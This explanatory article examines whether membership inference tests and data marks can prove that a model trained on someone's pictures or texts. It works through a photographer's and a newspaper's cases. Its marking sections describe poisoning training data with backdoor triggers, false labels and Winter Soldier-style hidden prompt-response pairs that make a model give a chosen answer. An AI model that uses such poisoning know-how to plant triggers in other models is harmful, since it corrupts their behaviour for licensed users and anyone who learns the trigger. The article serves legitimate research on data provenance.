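Suppose the rescaled loss averages 1.0 in the models trained with the portrait and 1.4 in the others, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both groups. If the suspect model's loss is 1.0, the ratio is about 7.4, which favours membership. If it is 1.2, the ratio is 1 and the test gives no information. For an easier picture, a loss of 1.0 could count against membership.

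With 256 reference models, the likelihood ratio test caught 8.4% of members while wrongly flagging 0.1% of non-members. At the same error rate, the loss threshold caught almost none. A version that needs less compute uses only reference models trained without the example, and measures how often they fit it as well as the suspect model does. The 256 reference models were small image models that each took about six minutes to train, but nobody could afford to train 256 copies of a commercial language model to settle one claim.

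### Why false accusations matter most

Average accuracy doesn't show whether a test is ever certain. Carlini and colleagues imagine one test that identifies 0.1% of people perfectly and guesses about everyone else, and another that is right 50.05% of the time about everybody. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first could support an accusation.

The better measure of a test is its true positive rate, the share of members it catches, at a low false positive rate. Many studies instead report the AUC, the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC is useful for comparing methods, but it averages over many settings, including ones that would falsely accuse half of all innocent developers.

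Test conditions also affect the results. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that the share of the likelihood ratio test's accusations that were correct fell substantially from near-perfect levels when the researchers used models trained to avoid overfitting and assumed that few of the candidates were members.

### Results on language models

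Until about 2024, many researchers tested these methods by comparing texts from before and after a model's training cutoff. In *LLM Dataset Inference*, Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) checked one of the methods, which looks only at the words a model rated least likely. Its AUC was close to 0.7 on Wikipedia articles from before and after 2023, but about 0.5 on articles that a dataset's builders had divided into training and test sets. When the researchers replaced the supposed training articles with ones the model had never trained on, the AUC was 0.7 again, so the method had been detecting the articles' age.

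*Excess Separability* (2026) describes two studies that reached similar results. Duan and colleagues found that tests for training data performed barely above chance on models with up to 12 billion parameters. Das and colleagues separated older from newer texts well without using the model.

These failures left open whether the tests were weak or the signal was faint. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, to run the likelihood ratio test properly. With the usual single pass through the training data, the AUC ranged from about 0.55 to 0.70. Ten passes raised it to 0.80 for one model.

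Of the 1,000 texts with the highest scores in one experiment, 713 had been in the training data, well above the 500 expected by chance. A claimant relying on those scores would still have made 287 false accusations. The predictions for many texts also flipped when the researchers changed the order of the training data. But the test did detect training texts that extraction would miss, since recovering even the easiest of the 713 would have taken more than 230,000 attempts.

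The most informative experiment so far comes from Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They used OLMo 2 1B, a one-billion-parameter model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes its training data and the order in which the model processes them. The researchers paired 7,814 documents with others of similar source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one from each pair to insert. They then repeated a late stage of training, covering 50 billion tokens, with the chosen documents replacing some of the original data. The institute's own model, which had never processed the inserted documents, served as the comparison.

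The main analysis covers 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model and processed once. In 85% of the pairs, training raised the probability of the inserted document more than that of its partner, so a single exposure has a measurable effect. But even with the twin as its reference, the planned test caught only 3.8% of members at a 1% false positive rate. A version that allowed for the noise in each document's score caught 8.8%. Without a reference model, no test caught more than 1.6%, compared with 1% for guessing.

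A 1% false positive rate is also too high when members are rare. If 200 of 100,000 candidate documents were members, a test with these rates would correctly flag about 8 of them and wrongly flag about 998 others, so more than 99% of the flagged documents would not be members. If half of the candidates were members, 79% of the flagged documents would be members.

Some documents are much easier to detect than others. With a separate threshold for each type of document, the test detected 52% of the short posts from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, but only 5.5% of scientific papers. Repetition also made papers easier to detect. The test detected about 6% of papers inserted once, 14% of those inserted twice, 41% of those inserted four times and 79% of those inserted eight times, though each of the higher figures is based on only about 100 pairs. After the later training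 that turns a model into a chatbot, 89% of the average effect remained.

Fine-tuning, in which a developer further trains an existing model on a smaller dataset, also leaves stronger traces. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) reports AUCs of 0.86 and 0.91 for two small language models fine-tuned on Wikipedia. A company that fine-tunes a model on one photographer's portfolio is therefore easier to catch than one that scraped his portrait along with billions of other pictures.

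Near-copies cause a different kind of error. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that tests often flag non-members that closely resemble a member, and described how a company accused in court could use this to discredit an auditor. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) concludes that, for the same reason, a high score cannot prove an individual copyright or licensing claim. The error matters less to the photographer if the near-copy is a cropped version of his own portrait, because he holds the copyright in that too, but it matters a great deal if his case depends on which website the developer copied.

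### Pooling weak signals

One toss tells you almost nothing about a coin that lands heads 55% of the time, but 1,000 tosses will usually expose it. Dataset inference applies the same idea to a whole collection, such as a newspaper's archive or a photographer's portfolio. The version by Maini and colleagues has four steps:

1. The claimant supplies the suspect texts and a comparable set that the developer cannot have used, such as unpublished drafts.
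2. A neutral arbiter with access to the model's loss runs 52 membership tests on half of each set.
3. A simple statistical model learns from these halves which tests best separate the two sets.
4. The arbiter uses it to score the remaining halves, then checks whether the average scores differ by more than chance would explain.

The last step gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the developer had not trained on the suspect texts. Maini and colleagues tried the method on the Pythia models, whose training data are public. With 1,000 passages, it correctly identified the training data in all 20 parts of the collection at p-values below 0.1, many of them far lower. It raised no false alarms when both sets were new to the model. However, a threshold of 0.1 would be lenient in court, since it allows a false accusation in one innocent case out of ten.

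Banaei and colleagues found that pooling works with surprisingly few documents if the comparison is good. The table shows how many matched pairs they needed for an 80% chance of detecting training at the 5% significance level.

| Reference model | AUC for one document | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint from before the last training stage | 0.603 | 87 |
| Same data in a different order | 0.745 | 14 |
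| Exact twin without the documents | 0.767 | 13 |

Pooling also makes a bad comparison look more convincing. Banaei and colleagues compared 13 scientific papers that they had never inserted into the training data with unseen StackExchange posts. The method wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. Most of the inserted text came from other scientific papers, and training on it had made the model better at predicting scientific papers in general. For a paper the model had never processed, this general gain was about 1.8 times the extra gain from training on a particular paper.

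A claimant therefore needs unseen material that closely matches the suspect dataset, and few have it. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports that even small differences in topic between blog posts produced many false positives, and proposes using a language model to write the comparison texts. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) tested this method on small datasets, and it gave the right answer in only 12 of 32 cases because the real and synthetic texts were too easy to tell apart. For one dataset, the difference between them largely disappeared when the text generator was trained on nearly all of the dataset. This approach might suit the owner of a large archive, but not a novelist with three books.

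### Models that return only features or text

Most of these tests need the probabilities a model assigns to words, which commercial services often hide. Some services return only features, which are lists of numbers that summarise a picture or text. *Dataset Ownership Verification for Pre-trained Masked Models* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for this situation. It applies to models that learn by predicting hidden parts of their training examples.

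The dataset's owner trains a small program called a decoder on some of the published pictures. The decoder learns to predict the features of a whole picture from a version with parts hidden. The owner then measures the decoder's errors on the remaining published pictures and on a private set. The decoder has seen neither group before, so if it does better on the published pictures, the suspect model probably trained on them.

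Xie and colleagues tried this on 14 models trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, and got p-values of 0.03 or lower for all of them. For three datasets that the models' developers had not used, the p-values were 0.72 or higher. The test needed only about 3% of ImageNet. But the researchers had an ideal private set, ImageNet's own test pictures, and models of this kind process their training pictures hundreds of times. A web crawl would leave a much weaker trace in a model trained on it only once.

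*Hey, That's My Data!* (2025) presents a method for testing language models that return only text. The tester fine-tunes the suspect model on part of the dataset and compares its answers before and after. The answers should change more if the model was trained on the dataset, because fine-tuning revives material the model had partly lost. The paper reports near-perfect separation between training data and new data for a model with 20 billion parameters. However, the tester needs a provider that allows fine-tuning and a comparison set that the model has never processed.

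Neither method would help the photographer with an image generator that returns only pictures.

### Forty flags in a thousand

Suppose a newspaper runs a membership test on 1,000 of its articles and the test flags 40. The newspaper's expert measured a false positive rate of 1% on articles published after the model's release.

If the developer had used none of the articles, the expert would expect about 10 flags. Assuming the articles are independent of each other, the probability of getting 40 or more by chance is less than one in a trillion. The newspaper's case seems overwhelming.

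The 1% false positive rate came from newer articles. The older ones cover events that other newspapers, encyclopaedias and blogs also described, and the model may have trained on those accounts. Its loss on the older articles would then be lower even if the developer had never copied the newspaper. If the actual false positive rate on the older articles is 4%, the test would wrongly flag 40 of every 1,000 on average.

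Testing more articles would not help. With 400 flags from 10,000 articles, a calculation that assumes a 1% false-positive rate would make the evidence of training look even stronger, but if the true rate is 4%, a model that never trained on them would be expected to produce the same 400 flags. The expert has to establish the rate for these articles, and the uncertainty can be much larger than the difference between 1% and 4%. In the OLMo experiment, a cutoff that should in theory have flagged 1% of non-members flagged 48% of them.

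### Why nobody can measure the rate

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that this problem has no general solution for commercial models. They define the false positive rate for a claim about data x as

FPR = Pr[T(f, x) ∈ S], where f is a model trained without x

Here T is the test's score and S is the range of scores that leads to an accusation. To measure the false positive rate for the portrait, someone would have to train the same generator many times without the portrait and count how often the test still flags it. An outsider does not know the rest of the training data or the exact procedure, and could not afford to train so many models.

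Experts instead take the one model they have and count how often the test flags other unseen examples. Zhang and colleagues show that this estimate can be very different from the true false positive rate. If models trained without the portrait fit it very well half the time but always fit other unseen pictures badly, the test would never flag the other pictures. The estimated false positive rate would then be zero, but the true rate for the portrait would be 50%.

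Choosing better comparison examples only partly helps. An expert could compare articles published just before and just after the training cutoff, which removes most of the difference in age. But this provides little evidence about older articles. The developer may also have last scraped the newspaper a year before the official cutoff, in which case none of the tested articles would be in the training data.

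The photographer might get a better comparison from the other frames of the baker's sitting, which he never published. Maini and colleagues suggest using an author's drafts in a similar way. But the photographer published the frame he liked best, so it may differ from the others in ways that affect the model's loss.

Publication also changes what else is in the training data. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random and could equally have picked Leo Osborne. A model trained on Wikipedia but not on the novels would still assign "Harry Potter" a far higher probability, because so many people have written about him. A fair comparison would require replacing every mention of Harry Potter on the web, along with everything the books inspired, and retraining the model.

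This objection is much weaker for a baker's portrait that nobody has discussed or copied, but obscure works are also the hardest to detect. Repetition across the web makes a work easier to detect, but also makes it more likely that the developer got the material from somebody else.

### Replies to the argument

Researchers may be able to correct for differences between examples that were in the training data and examples that were not. *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld and colleagues, 2026) compares training on an example to giving a patient a drug. Retraining a model with and without randomly chosen examples resembles a clinical trial, while testing a finished model resembles an observational study, in which the treated and untreated patients may differ from the start. The paper adapts statistical methods from observational studies and reports that they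 correct the bias in earlier evaluations of language models.

The method estimates how well a test works on average. It cannot show whether training on one particular portrait changed that portrait's score, because nobody observes the same model trained both with and without it. The correction also requires that each kind of example had some chance of being included and some chance of being left out, but articles published after the cutoff had no chance of being included.

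Other researchers control the share of false accusations directly. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) offers a procedure that can be added to existing tests, and *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) presents another. Both are clearly better than choosing a threshold by eye, but they still depend on suitable non-members for calibration and may identify few or no members. When Banaei and colleagues applied a control of this kind, aiming for at most 5% false accusations, their planned test identified no members. The version adjusted for noise identified about 54 of 4,832, and only when half of the candidates were members.

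The OLMo experiment partly answers this, because the researchers had a model trained without the data. Others could do the same for open models, but only the developer could do it for a closed model, and a court would have to order it to. A court with that power could also order an inspection of the training data, which would be cheaper and more conclusive. Testing the model is most useful when the records are missing or the court does not trust them.

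Zhang and colleagues also ask for more certainty than some legal rules require. In a civil case, a test result could be one piece of evidence among several. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 20% chance that the developer used an article, and a test then flags it. If the test flags 3.8% of members and 1% of non-members, the chance rises to about 49%. But if the true false positive rate is 4%, the chance stays at about 19%, so the judge needs to know that rate. Under the French Senate's bill, a flag might count as one of the clues that trigger the presumption of use.

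### Evidence they would accept

Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of proof. One is extracting a long passage from the model, which works only if the model has memorised it. They estimate the false positive rate as roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. If a passage could continue in a trillion equally plausible ways, a tester who tries 1,000 prompts has about a one in a billion chance of getting the exact text by luck. Nobody can count the plausible continuations precisely, but a long, unusual passage has an enormous number of them.

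Canaries and data marks are signals that the owner adds to the data before publishing it. Because the owner chooses the signal at random, the chance that a model not trained on the data would respond to it can be calculated from that choice, without retraining the model. The photographer could still add a signal to his next portrait, but it is too late for the baker's portrait, which is already online.

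## Marking data so that its use can be detected

Publishers planted marks in their work long before machine learning. Mapmakers drew streets that did not exist, Rural printed four false telephone listings, and BoligPortal advertised twelve invented flats. If one of these inventions appeared in a rival's product, the rival had copied it. A trained model rarely reproduces a particular item this plainly, so the owner of a mark usually has to look for a statistical trace. But if the owner plants the mark at random, anyone can calculate the test's false positive rate, which is not possible for tests on ordinary data.

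### Why a random draw settles the false positive rate

Membership inference on an ordinary article is weak evidence because nobody knows how a model trained without that article would have scored on it. A canary avoids this problem. It is a randomly chosen example added to data only to test whether a model was trained on it. Privacy researchers use canaries to measure how much a model leaks about its training data. *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* (2023) describes how they put some random strings into the data and withhold others for comparison. Zhang and colleagues show how a data owner can use the same comparison to prove that a model was trained on their data.

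Suppose a newspaper wants to mark an article:

1. It generates 1,000 strings of random characters, all of the same length.
2. It draws one string at random, hides it in the article's web page and keeps the other 999 private.
3. When a new model comes out, it measures the model's loss on all 1,000 strings and sorts them from lowest to highest.
4. It concludes that the developer used the article only if the published string comes first.

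If the developer never used the page, the model will still rank the strings in some order. One of them may happen to resemble a common product code and have a very low loss. But that string would come first whichever one the newspaper had published, and the newspaper had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of drawing it. The probability of a false accusation is therefore 1/1,000. If the newspaper accepts any of the top k places among N candidates, the general rule is

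false positive rate ≤ k/N

Accepting any of the top ten places out of 1,000, for example, gives a rate of at most 1%.

The newspaper does not need to know the developer's methods or what else was in the training data, because the randomness in the calculation comes from the newspaper's own draw, not from a training run that it cannot repeat.

One canary may not be enough, because a model trained on the article might still rank the published string only 60th out of 1,000. The newspaper can mark ten articles, each with its own list of 1,000 strings and its own random draw. If a model was trained on none of them, each published string has a 1 in 10 chance of landing in the top tenth of its list. The chance that all ten do so is (1/10)¹⁰, or 1 in 10 billion, and the chance that seven or more do so is about 1 in 110,000. Multiplying the probabilities is valid even though all ten tests use the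 same model, because the newspaper made ten separate draws.

The calculation holds only if the newspaper draws every string with equal probability, so an editor cannot pick one that looks good. Publishing the string must also leave the rest of the web unchanged. A name like Harry Potter fails this condition because other people write about it, but nobody is likely to quote a meaningless code that readers never notice. The newspaper must also report all its tests. If it tried the same canary on 1,000 unrelated models, it should expect about one to rank the published string first by luck.

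### Families of marks

Owners can mark data in several ways, and each requires different access to the suspect model.

| Type of mark | What the owner adds | What the tester needs from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Canary or copyright trap | Random or invented text | The loss on a given text |
| Word-pair mark | Light edits that bring chosen words together | Generated text |
| Backdoor trigger | A pattern, often with a false label | Final answers |
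| "Radioactive" mark | Tiny changes to pictures in a random direction | The parameters, or the loss if much of the data carries the mark |
| Altered hard images | Tiny changes to pictures that models find difficult | The probability of each category |
| Indirect mark | Texts that teach a secret response without containing it | The likeliest next tokens |

### Traps in text

A canary works only if training leaves a measurable trace of it. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues tested this in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024), using a language model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens. They inserted traps, mostly machine-written passages, into 7,500 public-domain books. Each book had its own trap, repeated up to 1,000 times at random places. On books without traps, two existing membership tests did barely better than chance, with AUCs of 0.51 and 0.52.

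The table shows how well their best test separated machine-written traps in the training data from similar passages that the researchers had left out.

| Trap length | 1 copy | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| 50 tokens | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| 100 tokens | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.75 |

Only long traps repeated many times left a clear trace. A thousand copies of a 100-token trap add 100,000 tokens, slightly more than the average length of the books in the experiment, so no novelist could use this method in print. A news site could spread the copies over thousands of articles, in parts of the page that browsers do not display. Meeus and colleagues hid a trap in a web page this way and confirmed that the crawler software used by Common Crawl collected it. Less predictable wording also made traps easier to detect.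 Among the traps with the strongest signal, the AUC rose from about 0.65 for the most predictable passages to about 0.8 for the least predictable.

Hidden gibberish does not work for marking a dataset that customers will read or clean. Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang mark readable text instead (*Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, 2026). They randomly draw 250 pairs of common words, such as "primarily" and "occurs", and have a language model lightly edit the dataset so that paired words appear in the same item more often. To test a suspect model, they ask it to write 20,000 new items and count how often the words of each pair appear together. If the model was trained without the marked data, its output cannot depend on which pairs they drew. They can then compare the chosen pairs with all the others and calculate an exact p-value, by the same logic as the canary test.

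Huang and colleagues used this method on four models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, which they fine-tuned on sets of 1,000 marked exam questions. They detected the mark at the 5% level in 58 of 60 runs. When marked text made up only 0.7% of the fine-tuning data, they could still detect it in the two larger models but not in the two smaller ones. Marking the questions changed other models' scores on them by about half a percentage point on average. They did not test the method on a model's original training, where one dataset is a far smaller share of the data.

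Someone who contributes only a few posts needs a different approach. *SLIM* (Wu and Cao, 2026) publishes many versions of one passage, with similar openings but different continuations. A model trained on them continues that opening in unusually varied ways, which the tester can measure from generated text alone by asking for 60 continuations. One version of the test takes its threshold from the scores of unmarked passages, and the other compares the suspect model with the base model its developer started from. Neither has the guarantee that a random draw provides, so both depend on whether the comparison is fair.

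### Triggers and false labels

A backdoor trigger is a pattern planted in training data that makes a model give a chosen answer when the pattern appears. The owner of a picture collection might paste a small patch into the corner of some images and label them all "cat". A model trained on the collection learns to associate the patch with the label, so the owner can later add the patch to a picture of a dog and see whether the model answers "cat". This test requires only the model's final answer, which makes it practical for commercial services.

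The drawback is that the owner has deliberately taught the model a mistake. Licensed customers get the same fault as everyone else, and anyone who learns the pattern can trigger it. That may be tolerable in a model that classifies cat photos, but not in one that reads X-rays.

A model's response to a trigger is also weak evidence if the owner never tests other patterns. In *Radioactive data*, Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2020) tried a version of the method that left the labels correct. The model responded to their pattern, but it also responded to any similar random noise, so the result did not show that anyone had used their pictures. An owner should therefore draw the pattern at random from many candidates and check that the model does not respond to the others.

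### Radioactive pictures

Sablayrolles and colleagues proposed a gentler mark, named after the radioactive tracers doctors use to follow a substance through the body. An image classifier computes a picture's features and then uses them to choose a category. For each category, the researchers picked a random direction in the space of possible features and slightly changed the pixels of some of its pictures so that their features shifted in that direction. The labels stayed correct and the changes were invisible to the eye.

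Training on these pictures tilts the part of the model that recognises the category towards the secret direction. The tester detects the tilt by measuring the cosine of the angle between that part and the direction. Without training on the marked pictures, the cosine should be close to zero, because in a space with many dimensions a random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to any fixed one. With d dimensions, the cosine then has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d, or about 0.044 for 512 dimensions, so a cosine of 0.2 would arise by chance only two or three times in a million. The tester can also combine the results for all the categories, so that many slight tilts add up to strong evidence.

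The researchers marked part of ImageNet and trained standard classifiers on it from scratch. Marking 1% of the pictures was enough to detect their use with a p-value below 1 in 10,000, while the classifier's accuracy stayed within about 0.1 percentage points of its normal level. But this test requires access to the model's parameters. When the researchers could see only the model's loss, they needed to mark about 20% of the pictures.

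Even 1% of ImageNet is nearly 13,000 pictures, and the classifiers processed each one 90 times. The photographer's whole portfolio would be a tiny share of a collection of billions, and a developer may use each picture far fewer times. Radioactive marks are therefore much better suited to the owner of a large dataset than to him.

### HoneyImage

Zhu, Han and Yang (2025), in *HoneyImage*, try to get strong evidence from fewer pictures without using false labels. The name comes from honeytokens, which are fake records that security teams plant to reveal intruders. The method has three steps:

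1. The owner trains its own models to find the pictures in its collection that are hardest to classify. Whether a model was trained on a picture makes the most difference for hard ones.
2. It adjusts the pixels of these pictures slightly, over and over, to widen the gap in loss between a model trained with them and one trained without them.
3. It later compares the suspect model's loss on each altered picture with that of a model it trained without them. If the suspect's loss is much lower, the owner counts the picture as used.

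Zhu and colleagues tested the method on pictures of skin lesions, abdominal organ scans, satellite photographs and a general collection of small pictures. They treated a third of each collection as private and altered about 3% of the private pictures, or 1% of the whole collection. They then trained one model with the private pictures and another without them, repeated this five times and averaged the results.

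| Collection | Altered pictures | Correctly flagged as used | Wrongly flagged as used | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 100 | 80.6% | 13.0% | 0.887 |
| Organ scans | 252 | 86.4% | 17.5% | 0.913 |

The AUC was 0.965 for the satellite photographs. The best of three membership tests on unaltered skin pictures reached only 0.679. The method also worked when the suspect model had a different design from the owner's, with an AUC between 0.96 and 0.97 in three such tests on the skin pictures.

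These error rates are for single pictures. A false positive rate of 13% would be far too high to serve as proof about one photograph, but the owner has 100 altered skin pictures. On average, about 81 of them would be flagged for a model trained on them and about 13 for a model that was not. The gap is wide, but the researchers give no p-value for it. The canary calculation doesn't apply because the owner chose the hardest pictures instead of drawing them at random. An owner could get the guarantee that calculation provides by preparing 200 altered pictures, publishing a random half, and checking whether the suspect model fits the published half better than the other.

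The evidence on harm is also incomplete. Zhu and colleagues measure harm by how often a model trained on the altered pictures classifies those same pictures correctly. It did so for 98.8% of skin lesions and 94.9% of organ scans, compared with 1% and 11% for a common trigger that relies on false labels. These results show that the altered pictures kept usable labels, but not that a hospital's model would be as accurate on new patients, which a legitimate customer would want to know.

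The researchers used only small classifiers, with up to about 11 million parameters, and trained them on each picture 150 times. They did not test image generators, so the photographer cannot yet rely on HoneyImage against the company he suspects.

### Winter Soldier

Canaries and traps depend on a model memorising text that is in the data, which developers try to limit. Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Soldier*, instead teach a language model a secret response that appears nowhere in its training data. Training on any text moves the model's parameters in a particular direction, and two very different texts can move them in nearly the same one. The method uses this as follows:

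1. The owner draws a secret prompt of 256 random tokens and a random response of one to ten tokens.
2. Using a language model of its own, it calculates how training on the secret prompt and response would move the parameters.
3. It searches for other texts that would move them in nearly the same direction, and scatters copies of these texts through its dataset.
4. Later it gives the suspect model the secret prompt and checks whether each token of the response is among the 20 that the model rates likeliest to come next.

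Because the response is random, the false positive rate is easy to calculate. The vocabulary in the experiment had 49,136 tokens, so a randomly drawn token has about a 1 in 2,457 chance of being among the top 20 predictions of a model that was not trained on the marked data. If the owner uses four secrets with one-token responses, the probability of finding all four by luck is (1/2,457)⁴, or about 3 in 100 trillion.

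Bouaziz and colleagues trained models of 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters from scratch on 5 to 10 billion tokens, less than 0.005% of which came from marked texts. With four secrets of five tokens each, their test on the largest model gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁵⁵. An earlier type of canary test, run on secret sequences, gave about 10⁻¹⁵, and a membership test on 1,000 ordinary training passages gave 0.02.

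A p-value of 10⁻⁵⁵ rules out luck, but other explanations have a probability far higher than 10⁻⁵⁵. Somebody may have leaked the secret, for example, or the expert may have tested the wrong model. The researchers also report p-values for particular models rather than a detection rate across many independently trained ones, so it is unclear how often the method would fail.

Tests showed no significant loss of ability in the marked models. On one set of science questions, the unmarked 1.4-billion-parameter model scored 28.7% and the marked versions scored between 27.8% and 29.9%. But the models had little training and were weak to begin with. On a four-choice exam, all of them scored about 25%, the score expected from guessing, so that exam could not have revealed any damage.

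The marked share was tiny, but most owners may still be unable to supply it. In 10 billion tokens, 0.005% is 500,000 tokens. If the same share were needed in a training set of 10 trillion tokens, the owner would have to contribute 500 million tokens of marked text, or 5,000 novels of 100,000 tokens each. The owner must also be able to train a language model and know which tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) the developer uses.

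### What marks cannot do

Marks cannot protect data that is already public. Huang and colleagues think this limit applies to every existing method of marking datasets. The photographer could replace the baker's portrait on the directory's website with a marked version, but the old copies in web archives would stay unmarked. If a developer trained on one of those copies, the photographer's test would not detect it.

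Marks may also disappear before or after training. Developers routinely remove repeated and low-quality text, and a standard quality classifier rated all of Winter Soldier's marked texts as low quality. Traps copied many times are at risk if a developer removes repeated passages as well as repeated documents. Later training could also weaken a mark. Wu and Cao report that their mark survived common forms of later training, but Bouaziz and colleagues left the question for future work. Research has also shown that developers can evade marks. Failing to detect a mark is therefore poor evidence that a developer did not use the data.

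A successful test shows that the marked material influenced the model, but it may not show who copied what. If another site republished the newspaper's page with the hidden string, the developer may have got the string from that site. A model can also pick up a mark from another model. Sablayrolles and colleagues trained a second classifier to imitate the outputs of one trained on marked pictures, and they could still detect the mark if at least 2% of the original pictures carried it. In such a case, a court might blame a company that never had the pictures.

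A mark also does not give its owner a legal right to the data. Rural proved the copying and still lost. The photographer would still need to prove his copyright and, in Europe, a valid opt-out. The baker might learn from his mark that a developer had used her picture, but he would hold the secret needed to prove it.

Anyone can mark data, including someone who copied it. The directory's web designer could download a new portrait, add a mark and post it on another website. If a developer trained on that copy, the designer could present a strong test result and claim the portrait as his own. Marking therefore needs a dated record. In *SIGIL* (Weinberg, 2026), the owner places the marks and the method in sealed escrow with a third party when releasing the data. A trusted timestamp could serve the same purpose. The photographer's best evidence against the designer is still a timestamp on the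 original file from before publication.

The record should include the mark, the full list of candidates and the method of the draw. Otherwise the newspaper could wait for the model, find 999 strings with a higher loss than its published one, and present them as the original candidates. It could also cheat before publication by choosing a string that existing models already fit well, since a new model would probably fit it well too. To prevent both, the newspaper could timestamp its numbered list first and use a later public lottery to choose which string to publish.
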